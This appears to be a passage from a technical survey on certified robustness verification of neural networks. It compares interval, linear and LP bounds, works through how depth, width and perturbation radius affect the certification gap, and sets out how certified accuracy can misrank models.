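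Fast-Lin has no such jumps, but its bounds are a complicated function of the weights. Each slope is the quotient u/(u − l), and the limits u and l in later layers depend on the slopes in earlier ones. As a function of the first layer's weights, the final bound is a ratio of polynomials whose degree can grow exponentially with depth, whereas interval bounds are piecewise linear in those weights. Fast-Lin's bound can therefore have many more local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

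Existing methods differ in several properties at once, so Jovanović and colleagues also altered interval bounds directly. One version widened every interval before a ReLU by a fixed amount on each side. Another widened it by a varying amount that jumped as the interval's limits changed but never exceeded the fixed amount, so its bounds were tighter. With a maximum widening of 1, the fixed version reached 80.0% certified accuracy. The tighter version reached 81.8% with the fewest jumps. With the most jumps, it averaged only 57.0% and varied widely between runs, so the jumps outweighed the benefit of tighter bounds.

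This experiment is good evidence that jumps can harm training. It is harder to tell how much each cause contributes to the loss for CROWN or Fast-Lin, and the degree calculation gives only a worst-case limit. Jovanović and colleagues tried many modified relaxations, but fixing one problem usually worsened another, and none outperformed intervals.

The paradox also has exceptions. On a fully connected network for Fashion MNIST, CROWN-IBP training reached 41.1% certified accuracy, compared with 40.4% for interval training. In CTBENCH, which used the complete verifier for the final check, CROWN-IBP training beat interval training by about one point on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 but did worse at 8/255.

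### Learning from a robust teacher

Recent methods try to keep more of the accuracy of adversarial training without losing the ability to certify the result. De Palma starts from CC-IBP, which computes the loss on a mixture of margins,

(1 − α) · (margin at the attacked point) + α · (interval lower bound).

A small α gives a loss close to adversarial training, and a large α gives one close to interval training. He then adds knowledge distillation, in which the network being trained (the student) learns to imitate a teacher, here an adversarially trained network with the same architecture. An extra loss term penalises the squared distance between the last hidden layers of the two networks. For the student's layer, this term uses a mixture of its values under attack and its interval limits.

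The results below are averages over six runs. The verifier was OVAL, with up to 600 seconds per image.

| Dataset and radius | Method | Ordinary accuracy | Survived AutoAttack | Certified | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-IBP | 79.83% | 69.03% | 63.51% | 5.52 |
| | with teacher | 81.59% | 70.62% | 64.43% | 6.19 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CC-IBP | 54.13% | 36.06% | 34.89% | 1.17 |
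| | with teacher | 55.18% | 36.40% | 35.05% | 1.35 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CC-IBP | 41.31% | 30.00% | 26.45% | 3.55 |
| | with teacher | 43.86% | 32.30% | 27.61% | 4.69 |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64, 1/255 | CC-IBP | 26.41% | 16.75% | 13.56% | 3.19 |
| | with teacher | 28.62% | 18.35% | 14.12% | 4.23 |

The teacher raised the average of every accuracy measure, although the robustness gains on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 were too small to distinguish from variation between runs. In all four settings, accuracy under attack rose more than certified accuracy. The gap between them therefore grew, leaving more images neither certified nor successfully attacked, even though more were certified than before.

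The students remained far easier to certify than their teachers. OVAL certified 64.4% of the first 500 CIFAR-10 test images at 2/255 for one student and 1.2% for its teacher. The two models' accuracies under AutoAttack on the full test set differed by less than three percentage points.

All of these methods have settings that trade ordinary accuracy against certified accuracy, so results from a single network don't fully describe a method. In the CTBENCH study, Mao and colleagues varied the size of SABR's and STAPS's small boxes and the weight of MTL-IBP's interval loss. As training relied less on interval bounds, ordinary and certified accuracy rose together up to a point, after which ordinary accuracy kept rising but certified accuracy fell sharply.

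De Palma plotted similar curves for the weight of the distillation term, measuring certified accuracy both with branch-and-bound and with the better of CROWN and interval bounds for each image. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack rose steadily with the weight. Certified accuracy rose and then fell, peaking at a lower weight when measured with CROWN and interval bounds than with branch-and-bound. A developer who tuned the weight using those bounds would therefore set it too low and miss a network with more provably robust images.

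## How depth and width change the gap

Interval bounds are exact for the first layer of a network. The bounds for each later layer are computed from those of the layer before it. If the earlier bounds allow combinations of values that cannot occur together, the error carries into the next layer and grows. For example, when x is between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is always 0. Interval bounds correctly place each copy of ReLU(x) between 0 and 1, but the next layer's bounds are computed as if the two copies could vary independently, so the result is −1 to 1.

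Stacking layers multiplies such errors. For example, a network might repeat a layer that maps (x₁, x₂) to (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂), with no ReLUs in between. Two layers return (2x₁, 2x₂), so if both inputs lie within ε of zero, both outputs lie within 2ε. Interval bounds double at every layer, so they give 4ε. After four layers the true limit is 4ε and the interval limit is 16ε, and after six they are 8ε and 64ε. The propagation tightness τ, the true width divided by the interval width, therefore halves with every two layers.

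Linear relaxations handle this example exactly, but their errors accumulate through the limits on each ReLU's input. Doubling both limits doubles the largest error of that ReLU's triangle relaxation.

### Random weights and width

Mao and colleagues calculate how fast τ falls in an untrained network, where the weights are still random. They start with a linear network with one hidden layer of d neurons, and draw each weight independently from a normal distribution with mean zero.

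A single input affects a single output through d paths, one through each hidden neuron, and path k contributes the product vₖwₖ of its two weights. The true output width depends on |v₁w₁ + … + v_d w_d|, where positive and negative terms partly cancel. The interval width depends instead on |v₁w₁| + … + |v_d w_d|, where taking absolute values first prevents this cancellation.

Suppose all weights have standard deviation 1. The absolute value of such a weight averages √(2/π), so each term |vₖwₖ| averages 2/π and the interval sum averages 2d/π. For the true width, hold the v's fixed. The sum is then normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation √(v₁² + … + v_d²), which is close to √d when d is large. Its absolute value therefore averages about √(2d/π). Dividing one average by the other gives

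τ(d) ≈ √(2d/π) ÷ (2d/π) = √(π/(2d)) ≈ 1.25/√d.

The exact formula is τ(d) = √π · Γ((d + 1)/2) ÷ (d · Γ(d/2)), where d is the number of hidden neurons and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. It gives 0.125 for 100 hidden neurons and 0.056 for 500. The number of inputs doesn't affect τ because every input contributes the same averages. This τ is the ratio of two average widths, which can differ slightly from the average ratio across random networks.

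With ReLUs, about half the hidden neurons are inactive at any input, so the network behaves locally like a linear network of half the width. Mao and colleagues prove that τ is then larger by a factor that approaches √2 ≈ 1.414 as the width grows. In simulations on MNIST, they estimated this factor at 1.417 for a fully connected network and 1.423 for a convolutional one.

### Adding layers

For a linear network with L layers of weights, Mao and colleagues group the layers into consecutive pairs. Within each pair, the average true width is τ(d) times the average interval width. The absolute value of a product of matrices is never larger than the product of their absolute values, and the pairs are independent, so their averages multiply. This gives

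τ ≤ τ(d)^⌊L/2⌋,

where ⌊L/2⌋ is L/2 rounded down and d is the width of the narrowest hidden layer. For six layers of width 100, τ is at most 0.125³, or about 0.002, so interval bounds are on average at least 500 times too wide.

This limit overstates how tight interval bounds are, because it counts only the cancellation inside each pair. If all hidden layers have width d, carrying the same calculation through one layer at a time gives exactly τ(d)^(L−1), because cancellation can occur at each hidden layer. For the six-layer network, that is 0.125⁵, or about 0.00003.

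Smaller initial weights leave τ unchanged because they shrink the true widths and the interval widths by the same factor. Zhouxing Shi and colleagues devised a widely used initialisation that keeps interval widths roughly constant from layer to layer at the start of training. When Mao and colleagues tested networks initialised this way, the interval-based loss barely changed with depth, but τ still fell exponentially. A developer who watched only the loss would not notice how loose the bounds had become relative to the true outputs.

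### What interval training changes

The figures are very different after interval training. Mao and colleagues trained fully connected ReLU networks with six hidden layers on MNIST at radius 0.1 and certified them with the complete verifier MN-BaB.

| Neurons per hidden layer | τ | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.871 | 85.70% | 67.71% |
| 200 | 0.857 | 88.42% | 73.77% |
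| 400 | 0.803 | 90.31% | 79.89% |

An untrained linear network with six hidden layers of 100 neurons has a τ of at most 0.002, compared with 0.871 for the trained ReLU network. Width also affects τ much less in trained ReLU networks than in untrained linear ones. Quadrupling the width of an untrained linear network halves τ once for each hidden layer, which would divide it by 64 with six layers. In the trained networks, the same increase lowered τ by only 8%, while certified accuracy rose by 12 points.

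The theory does not apply to interval-trained networks because it assumes independent weights with random signs, whereas interval training favours weights whose paths agree in sign. Adversarial training does not favour such weights, and it barely changed τ in experiments by Mao and colleagues. The pessimistic theory is therefore a better guide to adversarially trained networks than to interval-trained ones.

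Depth is harder for training to compensate for. Mao and colleagues used interval training at radius 2/255 on CIFAR-10 convolutional networks with 3 to 13 layers. To see how well each network could fit its data under this training, they measured the share of training images that interval bounds could certify. Up to seven layers, the share rose, as expected from the added flexibility, and τ fell rapidly. Beyond seven layers, the share dropped and τ rose again.

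The bounds became tighter relative to the true outputs as fewer images were certified, so looser bounds cannot easily explain the drop. Mao and colleagues conclude that keeping interval bounds usable in a deeper network requires giving up more cancellation, which removes more flexibility than the extra layers add. That fits the data, but deep networks may also be harder to optimise with an interval loss, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

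Extra width had a steadier effect. As the standard seven-layer network was widened from half to 16 times its usual width, each increase raised the share of training images certified by interval bounds, though by less each time, and τ fell gradually. This agrees with the theory in one respect, since τ before training falls exponentially with depth but only as a power of the width. Training therefore has a smaller drop in τ to offset in a wide network than in a deep one.

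Mao and colleagues also give a reason why narrow layers are a problem in themselves. Suppose the data occupy only k dimensions of a much larger input space. A linear layer with k neurons can compress each data point, and a second layer can restore it perfectly. But if the k dimensions point in random directions, a small box around the input grows as it passes through these layers. For k = 100, the interval box becomes about 64 times as wide, and even the smallest box containing the true outputs becomes about 8 times as wide. Neither box grows if the layer has as many neurons as there are inputs, because it can copy them.

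The gains on test images were smaller. The table shows certified accuracy under MN-BaB for the standard seven-layer network and for one twice as wide.

| Dataset and radius | Training | Standard width | Double width |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 55.85% | 56.18% |
| | IBP-R | 60.87% | 62.03% |
| | SABR | 62.84% | 63.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 34.17% | 33.98% |
| | SABR | 34.12% | 34.95% |
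| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 19.46% | 19.92% |
| | SABR | 21.21% | 21.36% |

Mao and colleagues write that width helped in every setting, but interval training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is an exception. Most of the differences are under one point, and better tuning can change results by that much. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) used an automatic search for good training settings and found that many published results came from poorly tuned networks. The width figures also come from a complete verifier, so they do not measure how the gap of interval bounds changed. That gap could have widened, since τ tends to fall as networks get wider.

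### Relaxation error in random networks

The results on τ apply only to interval bounds. Linear bounds are exact on a linear network of any depth, so the effect of depth on them has to come from the ReLUs. Papamichail, Varsos and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Relaxation*, study this effect by replacing every ReLU with the sloping upper edge of its triangle. This makes the network linear, and they measure how far its outputs are from those of the original.

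Papamichail and colleagues generated 30 networks with 1 to 30 hidden layers and 2 to 100 neurons in each layer, drawing all weights and biases uniformly between −1 and 1. The average error grew exponentially with depth. Part of this growth occurs because the outputs get larger, since weights of this size make typical values two or three times as large at each layer. They therefore also divided the error by the largest output that interval bounds allow. This relative error grew too, but only linearly.

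The experiment provides limited evidence about verifiers. Papamichail and colleagues computed the ReLU limits for inputs within 0.025 of the origin, but drew their 100,000 test inputs from the whole cube between −1 and 1, whose sides are 40 times as long. Nearly all the test inputs were therefore outside the region where the triangles are valid, and a verifier would never use the relaxation there. The relative error is also hard to interpret because its denominator is an interval bound, which in a deep network can be far above any output the network produces.

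Their theoretical argument for exponential growth doesn't explain the experiment either. It requires every weight, multiplied by the slope of the corresponding upper edge, to be at least 1 in absolute value. The slopes are never above 1 and the random weights are almost all below 1, so these networks do not meet the condition. The growth comes from adding up many neurons in each layer.

To study the effect of the radius, Papamichail and colleagues trained an MNIST network with one hidden layer and a Fashion MNIST network with two. They picked one image per class and raised the radius from 0 to 1, this time drawing the test inputs from the same ball as the limits. The average error grew linearly with the radius. The share of inputs that the linear network classified differently from the original stayed low at first, then rose steeply, and was close to 100% from a radius of about 0.5 onward.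 Because these networks have at most two hidden layers, we can't tell from them whether the error would also grow linearly in deep networks.

None of these quantities is a certification gap. The linear network uses upper edges everywhere, which is only one of the combinations that the triangles allow. If it classifies any point in the ball differently from the original network, the LP bound with the same limits cannot certify that ball. But the LP bound can also fail when the two networks agree at every point, because another combination may give a negative margin. The paper also reverses two standard terms by calling convex relaxations complete but unsound. In the usual terminology they are sound but incomplete, so their certificates are valid.

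Tjeng and colleagues compared certified radii with exact distortions on MNIST networks with two or three hidden layers of 20 neurons, and there the shortfall did grow with depth.

### Certified accuracy from 50 to 200,000 neurons

Li, Xie and Li (2020) made the widest comparison across network sizes in *SoK*, a survey with its own benchmark. They used seven network designs, three fully connected and four convolutional, ranging from 50 neurons (fully connected A) to about 200,000 (convolutional D). They trained each design on CIFAR-10 twice, once adversarially with PGD and once with CROWN-IBP bounds, then ran many verifiers on the same 100 test images at radius 8/255. Each verifier had 60 seconds per image, and a timeout counted as a failure.

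For the adversarially trained networks, the table shows the better result of two complete verifiers, one based on MILP and one on branch-and-bound.

| Adversarially trained network | CROWN | Best complete verifier | Survived PGD | Possible gap of CROWN (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected A | 15% | 19% | 22% | 4–7 |
| Fully connected B | 6% | 7% | 23% | 1–17 |
| Fully connected C | 0% | 0% | 19% | 0–19 |
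| Convolutional A | 8% | 8% | 34% | 0–26 |
| Convolutional B | 1% | 0% | 33% | 0–32 |
| Convolutional C | 0% | 0% | 36% | 0–36 |
| Convolutional D | 0% | 0% | 41% | 0–41 |

The largest possible gap rises in every row, but the smallest possible gap falls to zero because the complete verifiers also fail on the larger networks. CROWN becomes useless on these networks as they grow, but the benchmark doesn't show how many of the images it misses are actually robust. Part of the failure could come from lower robustness rather than looser bounds, but this is unlikely to explain most of it, because the share of images that survive PGD rises.

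Certified training removes most of this effect of size.

| Network trained with CROWN-IBP | Interval bounds | CROWN | Survived PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected A | 27% | 27% | 28% |
| Fully connected B | 25% | 20% | 26% |
| Fully connected C | 30% | 22% | 34% |
| Convolutional A | 34% | 33% | 34% |
| Convolutional B | 35% | 20% | 39% |
| Convolutional C | 38% | 0% | 40% |
| Convolutional D | 28% | 0% | 31% |

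The gap of interval bounds is at most 4 points on any of these networks, and at most 3 on the one with 200,000 neurons. On convolutional A it is exactly zero for these 100 images. On the adversarially trained versions, interval bounds certified nothing, even with 50 neurons. Training therefore affects interval bounds far more than network size does, at least within this range of sizes. One point in these tables is a single image, so differences of a few points between designs mean little.

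A score of 0% can also mean that a verifier was too slow. On the certifiably trained version of convolutional A, the full LP method certified no images and Fast-Lin certified 26%. The LP bound cannot be looser than Fast-Lin's, so the LP method must have run out of time. The time limit probably explains some of CROWN's failures on the largest networks too. On convolutional C, DeepPoly, whose bounds are nearly the same as CROWN's, certified 7% of images, and the faster CROWN-IBP certified 32%.

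Complete verifiers have improved since this benchmark and might now narrow some of the ranges for the adversarially trained networks. But Kaulen and colleagues note that hard cases often still cannot be solved with a reasonable amount of computation.

A recent example outside classification shows the same dependence on training. In *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, Le, Duong and colleagues (2026) bounded the worst-case pixel error of networks that reconstruct images from noisy radio signals. They tested networks with about 8,000, 29,000 and 143,000 parameters, and regarded an error bound above 1 as useless. At the lowest noise level, DeepPoly's bound was 0.10 for the small network and 0.19 for the medium one. For the large network, it was above 1 at every noise level.

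Le and colleagues then trained the networks further with a penalty on the Lipschitz constant, a limit on how much the output can change for a given change in the input. For the large network, the estimated constant fell from 215.6 to 25.5, and the error bound at the lowest noise level fell to 0.08. Reconstruction quality dropped by about 2 decibels. They had no exact answers, so the improvement could come from tighter bounds, a less sensitive network, or both. The large network's input also had eight times as many signal values as the small one's, so its poor initial bound may not be due to depth and width alone.

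### Networks built to avoid the build-up

Errors do not have to accumulate with depth if the architecture prevents cancellation inside the network. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff, 2026) builds a network as the difference of two subnetworks that have no negative weights. Each subnetwork's output never falls when an input rises, so its smallest and largest values occur at two opposite corners of the input box. Two ordinary passes through the network find these values exactly at any depth. The bounds become loose only in the final subtraction, which treats the two subnetworks as unrelated.

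That loss depends on how the network divides its function between the two parts. For example, f(x) = 1 − |x − 1| has values from 0 to 1 when x is between 0 and 2. Writing it as x minus 2·max(x − 1, 0) gives bounds of −2 to 2. Writing it as min(x, 1) minus max(x − 1, 0) gives −1 to 1, which is half as wide. No split can give narrower bounds, because their width is at least the function's total rise plus its total fall, here 1 + 1. Fingerhut and colleagues prove this limit in general. They also add the width of the bounds to the training loss, which brought their networks to within 0.5% of that limit.

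On deep networks, the method's bounds were tighter than CROWN's and only 5.1% wider than those of α-CROWN, which uses extra computation to optimise the slopes of the lower lines. Restricting the weights reduced accuracy slightly. On an eight-layer model of a pendulum, the share of variation explained fell from 99.3% to 98.7%. These tests covered regression and small dynamical systems, where a function may rise and fall only a few times over the input box. An image classifier has thousands of inputs and may vary much more, in which case the method's lower limit on the width would also be high.

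## How the perturbation radius changes the gap

We can change the radius without changing the network, unlike the depth or the training method, so we can follow one network's gap as the ball around each input grows. The gap starts at zero, rises as the bounds loosen, and falls again once few inputs are robust. The share of robust inputs that the verifier fails to certify can keep rising as the gap falls, up to 100%.

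### Why the gap rises and then falls

At radius zero, the ball contains only the input. Every ReLU then has a fixed state, so the linear approximation is exact, as *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods* (2022) points out. Interval bounds are also exact because every interval has width zero. The bounds widen gradually as the radius grows. A correctly classified image starts with a positive margin, so even a very loose method certifies it if the radius is small enough. When the radius is small enough for the method to certify every correctly classified image in the test set, the gap is zero.

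When the radius is very large, hardly any input is robust. MNIST pixels range from 0 to 1, so at radius 0.5 every ball contains the same uniformly grey image. The network gives that image a single label, so only images of that class can be robust. They make up about a tenth of the test set, and the gap cannot be larger than that. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) calculates an upper limit on the robust accuracy of any classifier on a given dataset. On all four datasets tested, both this limit and the certified accuracy of trained networks fell steadily as the radius grew.

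Extending the running example shows what happens in between. Suppose the constant in the margin, 1.5 until now, is spread evenly between 0 and 1.5 across test inputs. An input with constant c is robust up to radius c, the LP bound certifies it up to c/2, and interval bounds certify it up to c/4.

| Radius | Robust | LP gap (points) | Robust inputs LP misses | Interval gap (points) | Robust inputs intervals miss |
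|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 90% | 10 | 11% | 30 | 33% |
| 0.3 | 80% | 20 | 25% | 60 | 75% |
| 0.375 | 75% | 25 | 33% | 75 | 100% |
| 0.75 | 50% | 50 | 100% | 50 | 100% |
| 1.2 | 20% | 20 | 100% | 20 | 100% |

The LP bound has a gap of 20 points at radii of both 0.3 and 1.2, but it fails to certify a quarter of the robust inputs at 0.3 and all of them at 1.2. Each method's gap peaks at the radius where the method stops certifying any inputs. Beyond that radius, the gap equals exact robust accuracy, which can only fall as the radius grows. The looser method stops certifying inputs at a smaller radius, so its gap peaks earlier and higher.

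### When ReLUs become unstable

Linear and LP bounds start to become loose when the first ReLU becomes unstable. In the original running example, this happens at any positive radius because all three ReLU inputs are zero at the origin. At the point (0.5, 0.2), the ReLU inputs are 0.7, 0.3 and 0.5, and changing each coordinate by up to ε can shift them by up to 2ε, 2ε and ε. So the second neuron becomes unstable at radius 0.15, the first at 0.35 and the third at 0.5.

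The true smallest margin around this point is 1 − ε. The LP bound equals this margin up to radius 0.15. Beyond that, the bound is 1.15 − 2ε, so it falls twice as fast as the margin and reaches zero at radius 0.575, although the network is robust up to radius 1.

The bound does not fall any faster once the other two neurons become unstable, because the relaxation is exact for both of them at the worst point of the relaxed problem. There, the first neuron's input is at its upper limit, where the triangle has no error, and the third neuron is on the lower edge h₃ = x₁, which is also exact at that point. In a related result, *Improving the Tightness of Convex Relaxation Bounds for Training Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (2020) proves that the relaxation is exact for a particular small network even though some of its neurons are unstable.

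In larger networks, the number of unstable neurons is still a useful indicator. *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods* describes it as a step function of the radius that rises quickly for large networks. *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (2023) also found more unstable neurons at larger radii, on both CIFAR-10 and an artificial dataset of concentric spheres. The count does not capture the full effect of the radius, because the triangle of an already unstable neuron keeps growing as the radius increases.

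Interval bounds can be loose even when every ReLU is stable. Around (0.5, 0.2), every ReLU is stable up to radius 0.15, but interval bounds give 1 − 5ε starting at ε = 0. They certify the input only up to radius 0.2.

### One network at several radii

Seeing this pattern in a trained network requires keeping the weights fixed while the radius changes. Salman and colleagues did this for a normally trained MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The table compares their LP-ALL results with the MILP solver's range for the exact robust error.

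| Radius | Exact robust error | LP-ALL certified error | Gap (points) | Robust inputs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 12.9–16.3 | 15–18% |
| 0.03 | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 17.0–45.3 | 33–57% |
| 0.05 | 53.37–94.04% | 97.95% | 3.9–44.6 | 66–96% |

The gap grows between radii of 0.02 and 0.03. Whether it shrinks between 0.03 and 0.05 is unclear, because the ranges at those radii overlap almost completely. The share of robust inputs missed rises at both steps, whatever the exact answers are for the inputs that timed out. The solver times out more often at larger radii, probably because more unstable ReLUs give it more cases to search. These timeouts widen the ranges, making the gap hard to measure at the radii where it may be largest.

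*Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations* (Chiu and Zhang, 2023) tests the same network with stronger verifiers, which narrow the ranges considerably. It also tests two robustly trained networks from the same study, one trained with PGD and the other with Wong and Kolter's bounds, both at radius 0.1. For each network, it uses the first 1,000 test images the network classified correctly.

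Their verifier is a semidefinite relaxation that needs less computation than usual because it stores its large matrix of neuron-value products as the product of two much thinner matrices. They also added bounds on neuron values, computed with linear programs. For comparison, they ran α,β-CROWN with a limit of 300 seconds per image, and their own implementation of LP-ALL.

Each range in the next table bounds the number of robust images. The lower end is the number that the semidefinite verifier or α,β-CROWN certified, whichever is larger. The upper end is the number that survived PGD.

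| Training | Radius | Robust images per 1,000 | LP-ALL certified | LP-ALL gap (points) | Robust images missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.02 | 898–910 | 686 | 21.2–22.4 | 24–25% |
| | 0.03 | 729–775 | 278 | 45.1–49.7 | 62–64% |
| | 0.05 | 267–401 | 10 | 25.7–39.1 | 96–98% |
| PGD | 0.10 | 791–831 | 314 | 47.7–51.7 | 60–62% |
| | 0.13 | 673–731 | 46 | 62.7–68.5 | 93–94% |
| | 0.15 | 535–626 | 11 | 52.4–61.5 | 98% |
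| Wong and Kolter | 0.10 | 855–868 | 829 | 2.6–3.9 | 3–4% |
| | 0.13 | 768–791 | 689 | 7.9–10.2 | 10–13% |
| | 0.15 | 672–727 | 545 | 12.7–18.2 | 19–25% |

On the normally trained network, the gap roughly doubles between radii 0.02 and 0.03 and then shrinks by at least 6 points. The ranges no longer overlap, so the unresolved images cannot account for this rise and fall. The PGD-trained network shows the same pattern, although its last two ranges are only about a point apart. On the third network, the gap is still rising at radius 0.15, where LP-ALL continues to certify most of the robust images. The share of robust images missed rises with each increase in radius on all three networks.

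CROWN's results on the normally trained network confirm that the gap peaks at a smaller radius for a looser method. CROWN certified 130 images at 0.02, eight at 0.03 and none at 0.05. Its gap was therefore at least 76.8 points at 0.02, the smallest radius, and at most 76.7 points at 0.03, so it was already falling while the LP gap was still rising.

The gap also rises and then falls as the radius grows when the perturbation region is a Euclidean ball instead of an l-infinity ball. On the same kind of images, LP-ALL's gap for the normally trained network was 18 to 19 points at radius 0.3, 46 to 50 at 0.5, and 34 to 45 at 0.7.

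The percentages in the two tables are not directly comparable because Chiu and Zhang left out misclassified images. Their sample also seems harder than average. At radius 0.03, LP-ALL certified 34.3% of the full test set but only 27.8% of the sample, even though leaving out misclassified images should raise the percentage.

### Networks retrained for each radius

Published results often give one row per radius, each for a different network trained at that radius, so the rows don't form a curve for any single network. The next table combines two such sets of results, both for MNIST networks trained with Wong and Kolter's bounds. The fully connected networks come from Salman and colleagues and the convolutional ones from Tjeng and colleagues. The MILP solver settled every image, so the gaps are exact. The figure in brackets is the share of robust inputs missed.

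| Radius | Fully connected: robust | Gap of linear bounds (LP-GREEDY) | Gap of LP-ALL | Convolutional: robust | Gap of linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 85.55% | 3.87 (4.5%) | 2.79 (3.3%) | 95.62% | 1.44 (1.5%) |
| 0.2 | 63.67% | 5.34 (8.4%) | 1.17 (1.8%) | 89.32% | 6.82 (7.6%) |
| 0.3 | 40.15% | 7.00 (17.4%) | 0.32 (0.8%) | 74.21% | 9.24 (12.5%) |
| 0.4 | 16.83% | 4.72 (28.0%) | 0.45 (2.7%) | 51.02% | 13.51 (26.5%) |

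With linear bounds, the gap on the fully connected networks peaks at radius 0.3 and then falls, while the share missed keeps rising. The gap on the convolutional networks does not fall, but half of the test images are still robust at radius 0.4, which leaves plenty of room for it to grow. On a larger convolutional design that Tjeng and colleagues tested at two radii, the gap rises even more steeply, from 1.7 points at radius 0.1 to 17.8 points at radius 0.3.

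The LP-ALL gap, by contrast, shrinks from 2.79 points to less than half a point as the radius grows, and the share of robust inputs missed is lower at every larger radius than at 0.1. Solving the relaxation exactly removes 28% of the linear bounds' gap at radius 0.1 and 95% at 0.3. On these networks, then, the linear bounds' gap at large radii comes mainly from their shortcuts and very little from the triangle relaxation.

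With its weights fixed, the network trained at radius 0.1, which is also the third network in Chiu and Zhang's results, had an LP-ALL gap that rose from at most 3.9 points at radius 0.10 to at least 12.7 at 0.15. The network retrained at 0.2 has a gap of only 1.17 points at that radius, although roughly two thirds of the test images are robust in both cases. Retraining evidently more than offset the effect of the larger radius, so the smaller gap does not show that the LP bound gets tighter as the radius grows.

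The number of unstable ReLUs in the convolutional networks helps explain how the gap changes with radius. Out of 4,804 ReLUs, Tjeng and colleagues found an average of about 121 unstable per image at radius 0.1, 116 at 0.2, 151 at 0.3 and 173 at 0.4. A fourfold increase in radius would normally make many more ReLUs unstable than this. Over the same range, the share of ReLUs provably always active rose from 32% to 91%, which makes the network nearly affine over each ball.

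This simplicity comes with lower accuracy. Error on unperturbed test images rose from 1.89% at radius 0.1 to 26.13% at 0.4 for the convolutional networks, and from 4.09% to 67.97% for the fully connected ones. Salman and colleagues remark that tight LP bounds are less useful when errors are this large.

Tjeng and colleagues took the weights for the radius 0.1 convolutional network from Wong and Kolter's original work and trained the other three convolutional networks themselves with code released later. Part of the increase from 1.44 to 6.82 points between the first two radii could therefore come from differences in training other than the radius.

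### Margin errors keep growing

The accuracy gap can shrink while the bounds get worse. In the extended running example, the LP bound's margin error equals ε for every input, so it keeps growing after the accuracy gap peaks at 0.75. This is consistent with the linear growth in average relaxation error that Papamichail and colleagues measured on shallow networks.

Chiu and Zhang plotted margins against the radius for their three networks. For each network, they averaged the lower bounds on 90 margins, covering all nine rival classes for each of the first ten correctly classified test images. For comparison, they plotted the average margin at the points PGD found, which is an upper limit on the average true smallest margin.

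They argue that every relaxation that runs in polynomial time must become loose at a large enough radius, since exact verification is NP-hard. This looseness matters only while the PGD margin is positive, because a negative margin proves the input is not robust. For Euclidean balls, their semidefinite bound stayed close to the PGD margin throughout this range, while the LP and CROWN bounds were much lower. For l-infinity balls, the semidefinite bound was again tighter than the others on all three networks. A simpler version of the bound, without the neuron limits, had a much smaller advantage over LP-ALL on the network trained with Wong and Kolter's bounds, especially between radii 0.1 and 0.15.

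These curves describe a typical margin, but a certificate requires all nine margins of an image to be positive. The average can therefore look good at a radius where the verifier fails on many images because of a single rival class. On the normally trained network, the semidefinite verifier left undecided 12 of the 910 images that PGD failed to break at radius 0.02, and 134 of 401 at radius 0.05. It took 87 to 229 seconds per image in the l-infinity tests, compared with 3 to 17 seconds for LP-ALL.

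## What the measured gaps say about certificates for larger models

On most large networks, incomplete verifiers provide the only available proofs of robustness, and exact verifiers finish on too few images to show how many robust images go uncertified. How much this matters depends on what someone wants to learn from the certificates.

One use of a certificate is to establish that a particular input is robust. Looseness does not undermine this use, because a loose bound can leave a robust input uncertified but cannot produce a false certificate. The remaining risks are bugs and rounding errors. In the main track of VNN-COMP 2026, the winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 instances, and Ladner and colleagues list one further answer as incorrect.

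Certified accuracy can also serve as an estimate of exact robust accuracy, though it is too low by the size of the gap. Salman and colleagues note that some applications need tighter estimates than others, and that networks can still be trained to a low certified error with loose relaxations. A developer who needs a guaranteed minimum can use the certified figure as it stands, but a researcher measuring how robust an existing network is also needs to know the gap.

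People also use certified accuracy to rank models, and whether the ranking is correct depends on the difference between the models' gaps. If model A's certified accuracy is 10 points above model B's, A's exact accuracy is also higher unless B's gap exceeds A's by at least 10 points. The ranking is therefore correct if both models have gaps of 40 points. If A leads by only 3 points, however, a gap of 1 point for A and 5 for B is enough to put B ahead in exact accuracy.

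### When certified accuracy ranks models wrongly

Gaps can differ about tenfold between networks of the same size. Salman and colleagues' results include two MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, both trained and tested at radius 0.1. The gap of the greedy linear bounds was 3.87 points on the network trained with Wong and Kolter's bounds and between 37 and 55 points on the one trained with PGD. The first network leads by 53 points in certified accuracy, but its true lead is between 1.8 and 19.9 points.

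In the same results, the greedy bounds could have ranked one pair of networks at this radius in the wrong order, but this is very unlikely, so the pair is not evidence of a reversal. The bounds certify 81.68% of images on the network trained with Wong and Kolter's bounds and 32.50% on the network with a single layer of 500 neurons. Exact robust accuracy is 85.55% for the first network and at most 85.64% for the second. The second network could be more robust only if at most eight of the 1,273 images that neither the MILP solver nor the semidefinite bounds settled were vulnerable.

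The clearest proven reversal is in CTBENCH, where interval bounds certify far more images on the interval-trained network than on the MTL-IBP one, although the MTL-IBP network is provably more robust. Another follows from the results of Li, Xie and Li for networks trained with CROWN-IBP. On the same 100 images, CROWN certified 27 for the smallest fully connected network and 20 for the second convolutional one. But PGD attacks showed that the fully connected network was robust on at most 28 images, while interval bounds certified the convolutional network on 35, so the convolutional network is more robust on these images. A ranking can therefore be wrong even when the networks share a training method and the verifier is normally fairly tight, though CROWN's 60-second limit may have contributed to this reversal.

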